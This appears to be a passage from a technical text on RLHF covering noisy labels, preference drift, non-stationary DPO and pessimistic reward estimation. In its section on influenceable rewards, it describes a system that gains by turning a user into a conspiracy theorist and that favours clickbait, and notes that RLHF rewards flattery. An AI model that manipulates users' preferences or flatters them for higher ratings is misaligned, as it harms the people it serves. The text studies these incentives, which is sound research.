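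Except for trimming, the methods that single out labels look for ones that are surprising given the other labels. A label can be surprising because the annotator made a mistake or because they sincerely hold an unusual preference. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, 20% prefer the long one, and nobody makes a mistake. The labels look exactly as they would if everyone preferred the short answer and 20% of labels were flipped. An ordinary fit gives the short answer a reward 1.39 higher, so with β = 1 the policy quadruples the odds of the short answer and still gives the long one sometimes. Under a loss corrected for 20% flips, the labels fit a unanimous preference for the short answer, so the reward gap grows without limit.

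Estimating each annotator's reliability doesn't solve this and can make it worse, because it most heavily penalizes the annotators who disagree with the policy most consistently. Suppose every label from one annotator contradicts the policy by a gap of 2. If the policy's probabilities stay fixed, full updates in RE-PO lower this annotator's estimated reliability from 90% to 55%, then to 14% and then to 2%. Once it is below 50%, their labels count as evidence for the responses they rejected. An annotator who contradicts the policy on only one pair in five ends up with an estimated reliability of about 89%.

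Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of MultiPref's annotators and found that it was high for most and low for a smaller group. These estimates can't show whether the smaller group was careless or had different preferences. The higher win rates can't show this either, because a policy that ignores unusual preferences would score higher with an AI judge that favors mainstream answers.

Pan and colleagues state the underlying assumption that clean labels must be more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are. They worry about attackers who imitate a consistent pattern. The opposite failure seems more common in ordinary data, where a correct label is inconsistent with the labels on similar examples because it concerns an exception. For example, an expert who rejects a fluent but false medical answer may contradict hundreds of labels that favour fluency.

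Pairs that are hard to judge raise a different problem. Zhang and colleagues sorted training pairs by how their loss changed during training, and called pairs with unstable losses and nearly random predictions ambiguous. They found that people would also struggle to decide many of these pairs. They treat the ambiguous pairs as noise, and report that a reward model trained only on the half of the data with the most stable, well-fitted labels led to a better policy than one trained on all of it.

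That is good evidence that hard pairs can hurt a small reward model, but dropping them distorts the reward gaps. If six people prefer A and four prefer B, the fitted gap should be 0.41. If a filter discards the four labels for B as surprising, the remaining six are unanimous and the fitted gap grows without limit. The model learns the size of a gap from how much people disagree, so removing disagreement makes the reward overconfident on the pairs people found difficult.

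Neutralising a hard pair is better than reversing it. If the original label was right, neutralising loses that label, whereas reversing also adds a wrong one. But a gap near zero can also result from two groups with opposed preferences, and an indifferent policy may satisfy neither. PLC-DPO barely responds to human disagreement. On MultiPref, its average weight on neutralising was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs on which people disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie.

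Asking annotators the same question again can distinguish those who are indifferent from those with a firm preference, and would also expose many misclicks. It wouldn't reveal misunderstood instructions unless annotators also gave their reasons. Low confidence scores from the methods above could help identify which labels to send back first. Rechecking labels would take more work than dropping or reversing them automatically, but if a suspected label was sincere, the annotator would lose a few minutes and the reward would still reflect that preference.

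## Learning when preferences change over time

A label that was correct when it was collected can teach a reward model the wrong preference if people have since changed their minds. Outdated labels resemble flipped ones, but they are concentrated in the older data and can outnumber the correct labels. If people reverse a preference after 80% of the labels have been collected, correcting for random flips makes the reward model worse, because it pushes the model further toward the outdated majority.

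### Sources of drift

Preference drift can arise in at least four ways.

- People change their minds, as some participants in the kidney study may have done.
- The pool of annotators changes. If a company replaces American contractors with German ones, the average label can shift although nobody's views have.
- The instructions change. Labels from before a team told its annotators to put safety first answer a different question from later ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even rewording the question can move people's choices.
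- The AI system influences people. Users who spend months with a flattering assistant may come to expect flattery.

A reward model can also change when preferences do not. Online RLHF collects labels during training, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that refits the reward in each round to all the comparisons so far. The preferences stay fixed, so the reward model changes only because there are more comparisons to fit.

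*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives another reason to refit the reward model. Whenever the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses people compare, so a new policy that writes different responses needs a new reward model. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, adding direct comparisons of A with C reversed the fitted ranking even though the annotators' preferences had not changed.

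A team can distinguish changes in people's preferences from the effects of retraining by keeping a fixed set of response pairs and collecting new labels on them at intervals. Because the pairs stay the same, a new policy or reward model can't directly change the labels. Using the same labelers each time also rules out changes in the labeler pool as a cause.

### Drift in real votes

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, came close to this test with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. A visitor can pick the better answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed, though the prompts varied.

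For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, since controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty lowered it only to 1.63 points. A changing pool of voters doesn't seem to explain it either, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters seen over at least a month. Newcomers were also stricter the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. The site identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.

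People's choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend. The 95% interval allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points during 2023, but that figure is based on far fewer votes.

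The Bradley-Terry model predicts this difference. If people's standards rise equally for both answers, both rewards fall by the same constant, which cancels in the comparison. A general rise in standards therefore changes ratings of single answers but largely leaves preference labels unchanged. The result doesn't rule out other drift in comparisons, because the stronger model's share is an average over every kind of prompt. A growing taste for short answers, for example, could raise that share on some prompts and lower it on others, with little change in the average.

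Both kinds of data allow some correction for shifting standards. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift in strictness from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which cut the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses standards that shift while people score an agent in real time. It assumes that a standard stays roughly fixed within a short window, so it creates preference labels by comparing only scores from the same window. It ignores differences below 5% of the scoring range.

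### The dynamic Bradley-Terry model

When the reward gap itself changes, the choice model needs a date. The dynamic Bradley-Terry model gives each time step t its own reward function:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)).

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) builds a version of DPO on this model, called non-stationary DPO. Every label needs a timestamp. The method trains on labels from steps 1 to T − 1 to learn a policy that suits people's preferences at step T, the present.

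The derivation follows the one for ordinary DPO, applied to the reward at time T. The only change is that each label's loss gets a weight that depends on its age:

loss = −γ^(T−t−1) · log σ( β · log(π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)) − β · log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) ).

The age discount γ is between 0 and 1. Labels from the newest step have a weight of 1, and each step of age multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13 or 14 steps. With γ = 1, the formula is ordinary DPO, which treats every pair equally, as Lambert points out.

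The choice model has a reward function for every date, but the method fits only the latest one, treating old labels as weaker evidence about today's preferences. Fitting only one reward function keeps the compute as low as ordinary DPO's, but it also means that the weights on old labels can't adapt to preferences that have stayed the same.

### Outdated labels or too few labels

Suppose a dataset has 100 time steps with equally many labels in each, and preferences changed at step 81. The new labels, from steps 81 to 100, are 20% of the data. With γ = 0.95, the weights for all 100 steps add up to

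(1 − 0.95^100) / (1 − 0.95) = 19.9,

and those for the last 20 steps to

(1 − 0.95^20) / (1 − 0.95) = 12.8.

The new labels therefore carry 65% of the weight (12.8 / 19.9). The weighting also makes the effective sample smaller, with a total weight equal to that of about 20 full steps instead of 100. The random error is only as large as in an unweighted fit to about 39 steps, however, because the many small weights still help to average it out.

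Suppose each step contains one label comparing A with B, and the true reward gap in favour of A was 1 until the change and has been −1 since. A sliding window, the usual alternative to age weighting, gives the most recent steps full weight and discards the rest. The table shows the gap each method would estimate on average, and the standard error from having so few labels.

| Method | Weight on new labels | Average fitted gap (truth: −1) | Standard error |
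|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equally (γ = 1) | 20% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| γ = 0.99 | 29% | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| γ = 0.95 | 65% | −0.27 | 0.29 |
| γ = 0.9 | 88% | −0.73 | 0.46 |
| γ = 0.8 | 99% | −0.97 | 0.74 |
| Last 50 steps only | 40% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Last 20 steps only | 100% | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 10 steps only | 100% | −1.00 | 0.71 |

Equal weighting gives an estimate that varies little between datasets but is wrong on average. With γ = 0.95, the estimated gap has the right sign but is only a quarter of its true size. With γ = 0.8, the estimated gap is nearly right on average, but the estimate from a single dataset could easily be −0.2 or −1.7. Of the discounts in the table, 0.9 has the smallest total error. Faster forgetting works better when there is more data. With ten labels per step, the random errors would shrink by about two thirds, and 0.8 would become the best choice.

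A window of exactly 20 steps does slightly better than any of the discounts, but choosing it requires knowing when preferences changed. A window of 50 steps still gives the wrong sign. Age weighting has no sharp cut-off, so it depends less on guessing when the change happened.

### How drift enters the error bound

Son and colleagues limit the total amount of change in preferences but make no assumption about when or how it happens. They measure how far the parameters of the best policy move at each step, and require these distances to add up to no more than a number B, called the variation budget. The same budget allows one large jump or many small shifts.

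They then split the error in the fitted policy into two parts. Write a label as 1 if it records A and 0 if it records B, and compare it with the probability of choosing A today:

label − probability today = (label − probability then) + (probability then − probability today).

The first bracket produces the learning error, which comes from randomness in people's choices and averages out as labels accumulate. The second bracket produces the tracking error, which comes from drift and doesn't average out. For example, if the probability of choosing A was 73% at the time and is 27% today, an old label for A, counted as 1, differs from today's probability by 0.73, of which 0.27 is randomness and 0.46 is drift. More labels from the same old step would reduce only the part due to randomness.

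A smaller γ reduces the tracking error by giving old labels less weight, but leaves less information to learn from. Son and colleagues balance the two by setting γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where d is the number of parameters. More drift calls for faster forgetting. With this choice, they prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of order

d · √B · n^(−1/4),

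leaving out logarithmic factors, where n is the number of labels. Four times as much drift doubles the bound, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels. For a reward that never changes, they cite standard methods whose bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), so that four times as many labels would be enough. Their conclusion that the rate matches stationary approaches is therefore true only of the slower results they cite.

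More labels also help less than the formula seems to imply. The theory assumes a limited number of labels per time step, so a larger n means collecting them over a longer period. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the total drift B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse, growing as n^(1/4). The bound shrinks with more data only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n.

The proof also requires a log-linear policy with bounded features and parameters, and only one parameter setting may represent the best policy at each time step. The reference policy's responses must vary in every direction of the feature space, which is a form of coverage, and every time step must contribute some labels. The team must also know B. This is the hardest condition to meet in practice, because a team that knew how far preferences had moved would already know much of what it wants to learn.

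### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues began with an artificial task with eight policy parameters and 16 possible responses. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33 and then stayed at their new values. Each of the 100 steps had 20 labels. At step 101, they measured reward accuracy, the share of new pairs that the trained policy ranked correctly.

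Non-stationary DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. The rotation has a total length of about 3.1, so the theory's formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, which is within this range. A sliding window of 33 steps reached about the same accuracy but needed more training steps. A window of 10 was slower still, and large windows lost accuracy because they included conflicting labels.

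In the other experiments, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. To test gradual drift, they used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on global issues with answers from different countries. The first third of the time steps used American opinions, the last third used German, Japanese or Brazilian opinions, and the steps between blended the two. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, while ordinary DPO and IPO, a related method, scored around 55%.

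To test sudden drift, the team labelled UltraFeedback prompts with one reward model before a chosen step and another after it. In a similar test on HH-RLHF's harmlessness prompts, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to safety. The advantage over ordinary methods reached 20 points when the switch came late and most labels had changed. When 70% or fewer of the UltraFeedback labels had changed, the methods performed about equally. When the labels shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, the advantage was more than 10 points.

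Another baseline added the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depend on time. It did no better than ordinary DPO on the survey questions. One likely reason is that the test step, 101, never occurs in training, so the model has to extrapolate.

When preferences did not drift, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Son and colleagues conclude that a team can safely use the non-stationary version without knowing whether preferences have changed. That seems right for a dataset of 10,000 labels but less so for a small one, where random error is a bigger problem. With γ = 0.95 and 100 steps, that error is about 1.6 times as large as with equal weights.

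Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in these experiments, in ways that suit age weighting. Preferences had always settled at their new values before the test, so no experiment shows what happens when they keep changing after training. On the helpfulness and safety data, the team also set γ with a formula that uses the step at which preferences switch. A switch at step 81 gives γ = 0.76, and one at step 51 gives 0.91. With real data, a team would have to guess that step, and the language-model experiments did not include a sliding window that used it.

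### Forgetting only what has changed

Someone who starts to prefer short answers probably still wants accurate ones. Giving older labels less weight discounts the evidence for both preferences at the same rate, so the model has to relearn the importance of accuracy from recent labels.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system designed to forget selectively. For each user, the system chooses among answers from several language models and sees the user's score only for the answer it chose. It tracks uncertainty separately for each direction in the space of answer features. Each score reduces uncertainty in the direction of the chosen answer. If its prediction of the score was further off than usual for that user, the system adds uncertainty back in that direction only. It also tries uncertain answers more often for users whose scores it has been predicting badly.

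They tested the system on PRISM, with simulated changes in users' preferences. Under moderate drift, it earned 4.0 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the simple rule of always choosing the answer with the highest predicted score. It beat sliding windows and age discounts by 3 to 10 points, and matched the simple rule when preferences were stable. However, the system added uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. This suggests that it often reacts to ordinary inconsistency, which is common in PRISM's scores, as well as to real change.

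Other recent methods adapt during use. *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of reviews, tracked a simulated user's interest as it moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another, though it lagged behind the change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a model on simulated users' replies. The model reversed a learned writing style when the user's preference reversed, and kept old preferences that were compatible with new ones. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining by inferring the current reward from a few labelled examples in the model's input. It also uses people's response times, because choices alone do not identify the reward in this setting.

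Studies using real, dated labels have examined changing preferences more than ways to handle them. Chen and colleagues measured how votes changed but did not train a reward model on them. Keswani and colleagues used people's earlier choices to predict later ones, but did not test whether weighting the earlier choices by age would have improved the predictions. Researchers could test age weighting directly on either dataset by fitting one model with age weights and one without, then comparing their predictions of later choices.

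### Which time's preferences to serve

Such a test would show how well each model predicts people's later choices, but an accurate prediction is not always a good guide to what the system should do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant must override either her earlier plan or her present wish.

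They study such cases with a model in which the reward function depends on a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it gains by changing what he wants, because converting him and then showing him more theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps.

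Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases where the system can cause one permanent change of preferences. If the best average rating after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Planning only one step ahead removes this incentive but leaves others. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users lose trust in its recommendations. Planning further ahead would let the recommender account for this loss of trust.

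A system that judges everything by Bob's initial preferences will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when the team learns his reward, and will convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will say each time that he wants to stay as he is.

A system that follows people's initial preferences can also change the people themselves. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him permanently unhappy with his life as a poet.

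Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock preferences in |
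| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop further, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
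| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would like it at least as much as having no active system. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition, because one version of him objects to the theories and the other objects to their absence.

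They place standard RLHF closest to final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore score well if it wins the annotator over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out unwelcome information. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the related criticism that labels are collected too early when the consequences of advice appear only after someone has followed it.

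Age weighting estimates preferences at a chosen date, and Son and colleagues choose the present. They acknowledge that this treats present preferences as privileged, in Carroll and colleagues' sense. They add that the trained policy will also resemble the initial-reward case, because future users will use a model aligned to preferences from their past.

Whether a policy should be fitted to current preferences depends on why preferences changed. If people have learned something, the newest labels are the best guide. New instructions can also justify giving old labels less weight, if the team endorses them. But when the pool of annotators has changed, weighting labels by age is a poor substitute for deciding whom the policy should serve. In the survey experiment, non-stationary DPO counts as successful when it replaces American opinions with German ones, which would be a failure if most users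 were American.

Age weighting is most dangerous when the system caused the change in preferences. If the labels from the last 20 of 100 steps come from people whom an earlier version of the system had persuaded, age weighting with γ = 0.95 raises those labels' share of the total weight from 20% to 65%. Training on them would strengthen the behaviour that had persuaded those people.

Keswani and colleagues likewise consider reweighting suitable for legitimate changes of mind and noise-robust training suitable for random inconsistency. Son and colleagues point out that the weights could centre on any date, with labels losing weight the further they are from it in either direction. A team could therefore use the same labels to fit a policy to Bob's preferences before or after his conversion, and each policy would score best when tested against the preferences he held at that time.

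## Pessimistic reward estimation and why it works

Giving old labels less weight leaves fewer labels to learn from, and even a large dataset has few or none for most responses a policy could produce. For example, response A might have beaten response B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, while response C beat B in 3 of 4.

| Response | Record against B | Estimated reward gap over B | Standard error | Two standard errors lower |
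|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −1.21 |

The best guess selects C. Pessimism, which judges a response by a low but plausible estimate of its reward, selects A.

The evidence for C is weak because a response only as good as B would win at least three of four comparisons with B 31% of the time. The problem grows with the number of candidates. If 50 responses are exactly as good as B and each is compared with B four times, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins all four, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate of its reward gap over B infinite.

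Pessimism can lead to a worse choice. If C really is better than B by 1.10, choosing A gives up 0.69 in reward. More labels would fix this quickly, since C's lower bound would rise above A's if C won 24 of 32 comparisons with B.

### From single responses to linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply the same idea to rewards that are a weighted sum of known features:

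r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the response, such as the output of a language model's last hidden layer, and θ is the list of d weights to learn. For each comparison, z is the difference between the two responses' features. The data covariance matrix Σ is the average of z zᵀ over all n comparisons. For any direction u in feature space, uᵀΣu is the average squared difference between compared responses along u, so it measures how much information the data contains about that direction.

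In the opening example, the two weights can be A's reward minus B's and C's reward minus B's. The matrix Σ is then diagonal, with entries 1000/1004 and 4/1004.

The method, called pessimistic MLE, has four steps.

1. Find the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂.
2. Form a confidence set of all weights θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) is at most a radius f. The small constant λ keeps the set finite in directions without data.
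3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any θ in the set gives it.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and long in the others. The lowest value of a weighted sum over an ellipsoid has an exact formula, so step 3 needs no search:

worst-case reward of π = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · √((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)).

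Here φ_π is the average feature list of the policy's responses, and v is the feature list of a reference response (B in the example). The first term is the best guess, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. The penalty for C is about 16 times the penalty for A because A has 250 times as many comparisons.

The worst case applies to the policy as a whole, so one set of weights has to be bad for all prompts together. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about every response separately.

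When λ is small enough, the radius f shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). It is also inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps, so it grows as comparisons become more lopsided. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. If A almost always beats B, another win adds little information about the size of the gap.

### How an accurate estimate can produce a bad policy

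Zhu and colleagues prove that the MLE is accurate in the directions the data cover, with an error of order √(d/n) when each direction is weighted by its coverage. They also prove that the greedy policy, which chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, can lose at least 0.1 reward on average at every sample size. Their counterexample has four responses to one prompt. Its two features are abstract, but we can think of them as flattery, with a true weight of −1, and a cited source, with a true weight of 0.1.

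| Response | Flattery | Source | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, with a source | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Flattering, without a source | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Plain, without a source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, with a source | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between the two flattering responses. These labels determine the value of a source precisely but carry no information about the value of flattery, because both responses flatter. The last comparison is between the flattering and plain responses that have no source, and the flattering one wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%.

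When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising with the weight on flattery, so the MLE makes this weight about as large as the assumed limit allows, roughly 1.4. The greedy policy then picks a flattering response and loses at least 1 compared with the best response. The average loss therefore stays near 0.27 even with a million comparisons. (The proof uses a cruder calculation, which gives the bound of 0.1.)

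The estimate is still accurate under the weighted measure. Its error on flattery is about 2.4, but only one comparison in n involves flattery, so this error adds only 2.4/√n to the weighted error. That is 0.11 for 500 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000. Such a reward model would also do well on held-out comparisons of the same kind, because nearly all of them would be between the two flattering responses.

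The pessimistic policy avoids flattery because a single label is consistent with a strongly negative weight. It then chooses between the plain responses. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error on the value of a source is 0.06, so the lower bound on that value is usually below zero and the policy usually picks the plain response without a source, losing 0.1. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and the policy almost always picks the best response. Its loss in this problem shrinks as 1/√n.

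Zhu and colleagues also simulated the counterexample with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The weighted error of the MLE shrank, as the theory predicts. The greedy policy's loss did not shrink, but the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. The simulation confirms the calculation but provides no evidence of how often real datasets have this structure.

The counterexample holds at every sample size only because the dataset always contains exactly one comparison about flattery, so the share of such comparisons shrinks as n grows. If they made up a fixed 1% of the data, 10,000 labels would include about 100 of them, and the greedy policy would almost always be right. The counterexample is still relevant to language models, because they have so many possible responses that some kinds will appear once or never in any dataset.

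### Why covering one good policy is enough

The proof of the pessimistic guarantee is short. Let J be a policy's true average reward and L its worst-case reward, both measured relative to the reference response. Let π* be a good policy and π̂ the one that pessimism selects. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case reward. The last bracket is never positive if the true weights lie in the confidence set, because L is then a lower bound on J. The first bracket is the amount by which the method underrates π*, which depends only on how well the data cover π*. Poor coverage of other policies does not loosen the bound, because it can only cause the method to underrate them.

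If every true gap in the opening example lies within two standard errors of its estimate, the chosen response can fall short of A by at most four of A's standard errors, or 0.26. This stays true if we add a thousand barely tested rivals, although the intervals need to be somewhat wider for all of them to contain the true gaps at once.

The same split applies to the greedy policy, with the plain estimate in place of L. The middle bracket is still harmless, but the last one becomes the amount by which the estimate overrates the chosen policy. Greedy selection favours overrated policies, so a guarantee requires accurate estimates for every policy that greedy selection might choose.

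*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by averaging the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π produces. Suppose the reference policy gives one good response half the time and each of 500 others one time in 1,000. This coefficient is 2 for the policy that always gives the good response and 1,000 for a policy that always gives one of the others. The number of labels that pessimism needs grows with the good policy's coefficient of 2, while the number needed to guarantee that greedy choice succeeds grows with the coefficient of 1,000. Researchers use "single-policy coverage" for the condition that the good policy has a low coefficient, and "all-policy coverage" for the condition that every policy does.

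Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only one comparison policy, which need not be the best policy. Zhu and colleagues note that their guarantee holds against any comparison policy, so with enough data, pessimism finds a policy nearly as good as the best one the data cover. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given coverage.

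Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that people have compared. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak to do this. The policy in the earlier example gives half its answers in a form that the reference policy produces one time in a thousand. Its coverage coefficient is 250, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 2.8, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28, which a modest error in the reward can outweigh. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself.

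### Choosing what to subtract

Preference labels provide information only about differences in reward, so a worst-case estimate is meaningful for how much a response's reward exceeds that of a reference response, but not for the reward of a single response.

Suppose one response has features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second feature. Without a reference, the penalty also includes uncertainty about the first feature, which both responses share. With λ = 0.0001, the penalties are 100.005 and 100 times the radius. These are large but almost equal, so the choice is nearly greedy. Subtracting (1, 0) as the reference changes the penalties to 1 and 0 times the radius.

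The choice of reference can change which response the pessimistic rule selects. In the opening example, suppose C is the reference instead of B. C's gap over itself is 0 with no uncertainty, so its lower bound is 0. A's gap over C is −0.69 with a standard error of 1.16, so its lower bound is −3.0, and B's is −3.4. The pessimistic choice is now C, the response with the least evidence. Zhu and colleagues' remark that subtracting a reference does not change the resulting policy is right for greedy choice but, as this example shows, wrong for pessimistic choice.

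Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature list in the data, which would rule out C. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) recommends subtracting the average reward of the responses in the dataset. With high probability, the trained policy is then at least as good as the policy that generated those responses, because the difference in reward between that policy and itself is known to be zero.

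### Rewards that are not linear

Zhan and colleagues also removed the restriction to linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink with more data. Zhan and colleagues instead define the confidence set directly by the likelihood. The set contains every reward function in the chosen class whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the maximum. The class could be, for example, all the reward functions that a given neural network can represent.

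A margin of 2 corresponds roughly to two standard errors. In the opening example, a gap of zero between A and B lowers the log-likelihood by 20, so the set excludes it. A gap of zero between C and B lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.5, so the set includes it and extends to a gap of about −1.0.

The coverage coefficient compares two kinds of error. For each candidate reward, it divides the average error in the gap between the target policy and the reference by the typical error in the gaps between labelled responses. It then takes the largest such ratio. The coefficient is small if no candidate reward can fit the labelled pairs well while misjudging the target policy. The loss is then at most of order

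coefficient × √(complexity of the reward class / n),

where the complexity is about d for linear rewards. The true reward must belong to the class.

When people compare whole sequences of actions, the data must cover whole sequences. If a target policy is twice as likely to take each of ten actions as the policy that generated the data, it can be 1,024 times as likely to produce the full sequence. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough. Pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty at every step, relies on rewards that the learner can observe step by step.

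The method is hard to carry out exactly because it requires searching over policies while finding the worst reward for each one. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty term, which leads to the minimax training that some practical methods use. Others replace the ellipsoid with uncertainty estimates from neural networks.

### Preferences that no reward function explains

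If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits their preferences. We can still look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time on average. Such a policy is an equilibrium of a game between two policies.

Pessimism needs more data when preferences don't come from a reward function. If they do, comparing A with B and C with B is enough to rank A against C. Otherwise, annotators have to compare A with C directly, because C might beat A whatever the results against B. The data must therefore cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent, a condition called unilateral coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy cannot be enough in this setting.

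According to *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026), a pessimistic method by Ye and colleagues (2024) has a loss of order 1/√n under unilateral coverage. Zhang and colleagues prove a faster rate of 1/n for a method that fits the win rates by least squares and uses them without a pessimistic correction. Both results measure success with a KL penalty included, and the faster rate depends on that penalty.

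### When acting on the plain estimate is efficient

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that pessimism is unnecessary for a 1/n rate under a KL penalty, both for general preferences and for the Bradley-Terry model. Its greedy method fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the best policy under that reward and the KL penalty. This policy is milder than the greedy policy in Zhu and colleagues' work because it still gives every response some probability.

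The proof relies on two properties of the penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy implies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

No reward estimate in this range can move the policy further from the reference policy, so data from the reference policy cover every candidate to some extent.

The other property is that small errors in the reward do little harm. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. Overestimating the reward of one of them by 0.4 lowers the penalised objective by 0.020, while overestimating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.005, so halving the error quarters the loss. Since the error shrinks as 1/√n, the loss shrinks as 1/n.

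The drawback is that e^(1/β) becomes very large when β is small. For the Bradley-Terry model, the number of labels that guarantees a loss no greater than a given target is proportional to (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1). This factor is about 120 for β = 1, about 1,800 for β = 0.5, and about 79 billion for β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is necessary. Their simulations used β = 1 and tested only online learning, where greedy sampling did slightly worse than methods that explore uncertain responses.

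The next table sets their assumptions for the Bradley-Terry model beside those of Zhu and colleagues.

| | Pessimistic MLE (Zhu and colleagues) | Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | True reward | True reward minus the KL penalty |
| Comparison policy | Any policy that the data cover | The best policy under the penalty |
| Reward class | Linear in known features | Any finite class that contains the true reward |
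| What the data must cover | The comparison policy | The reference policy |
| Loss after n labels | Order 1/√n | Order 1/n |
| Main cost | Poor coverage of the comparison policy | A factor exponential in 1/β |

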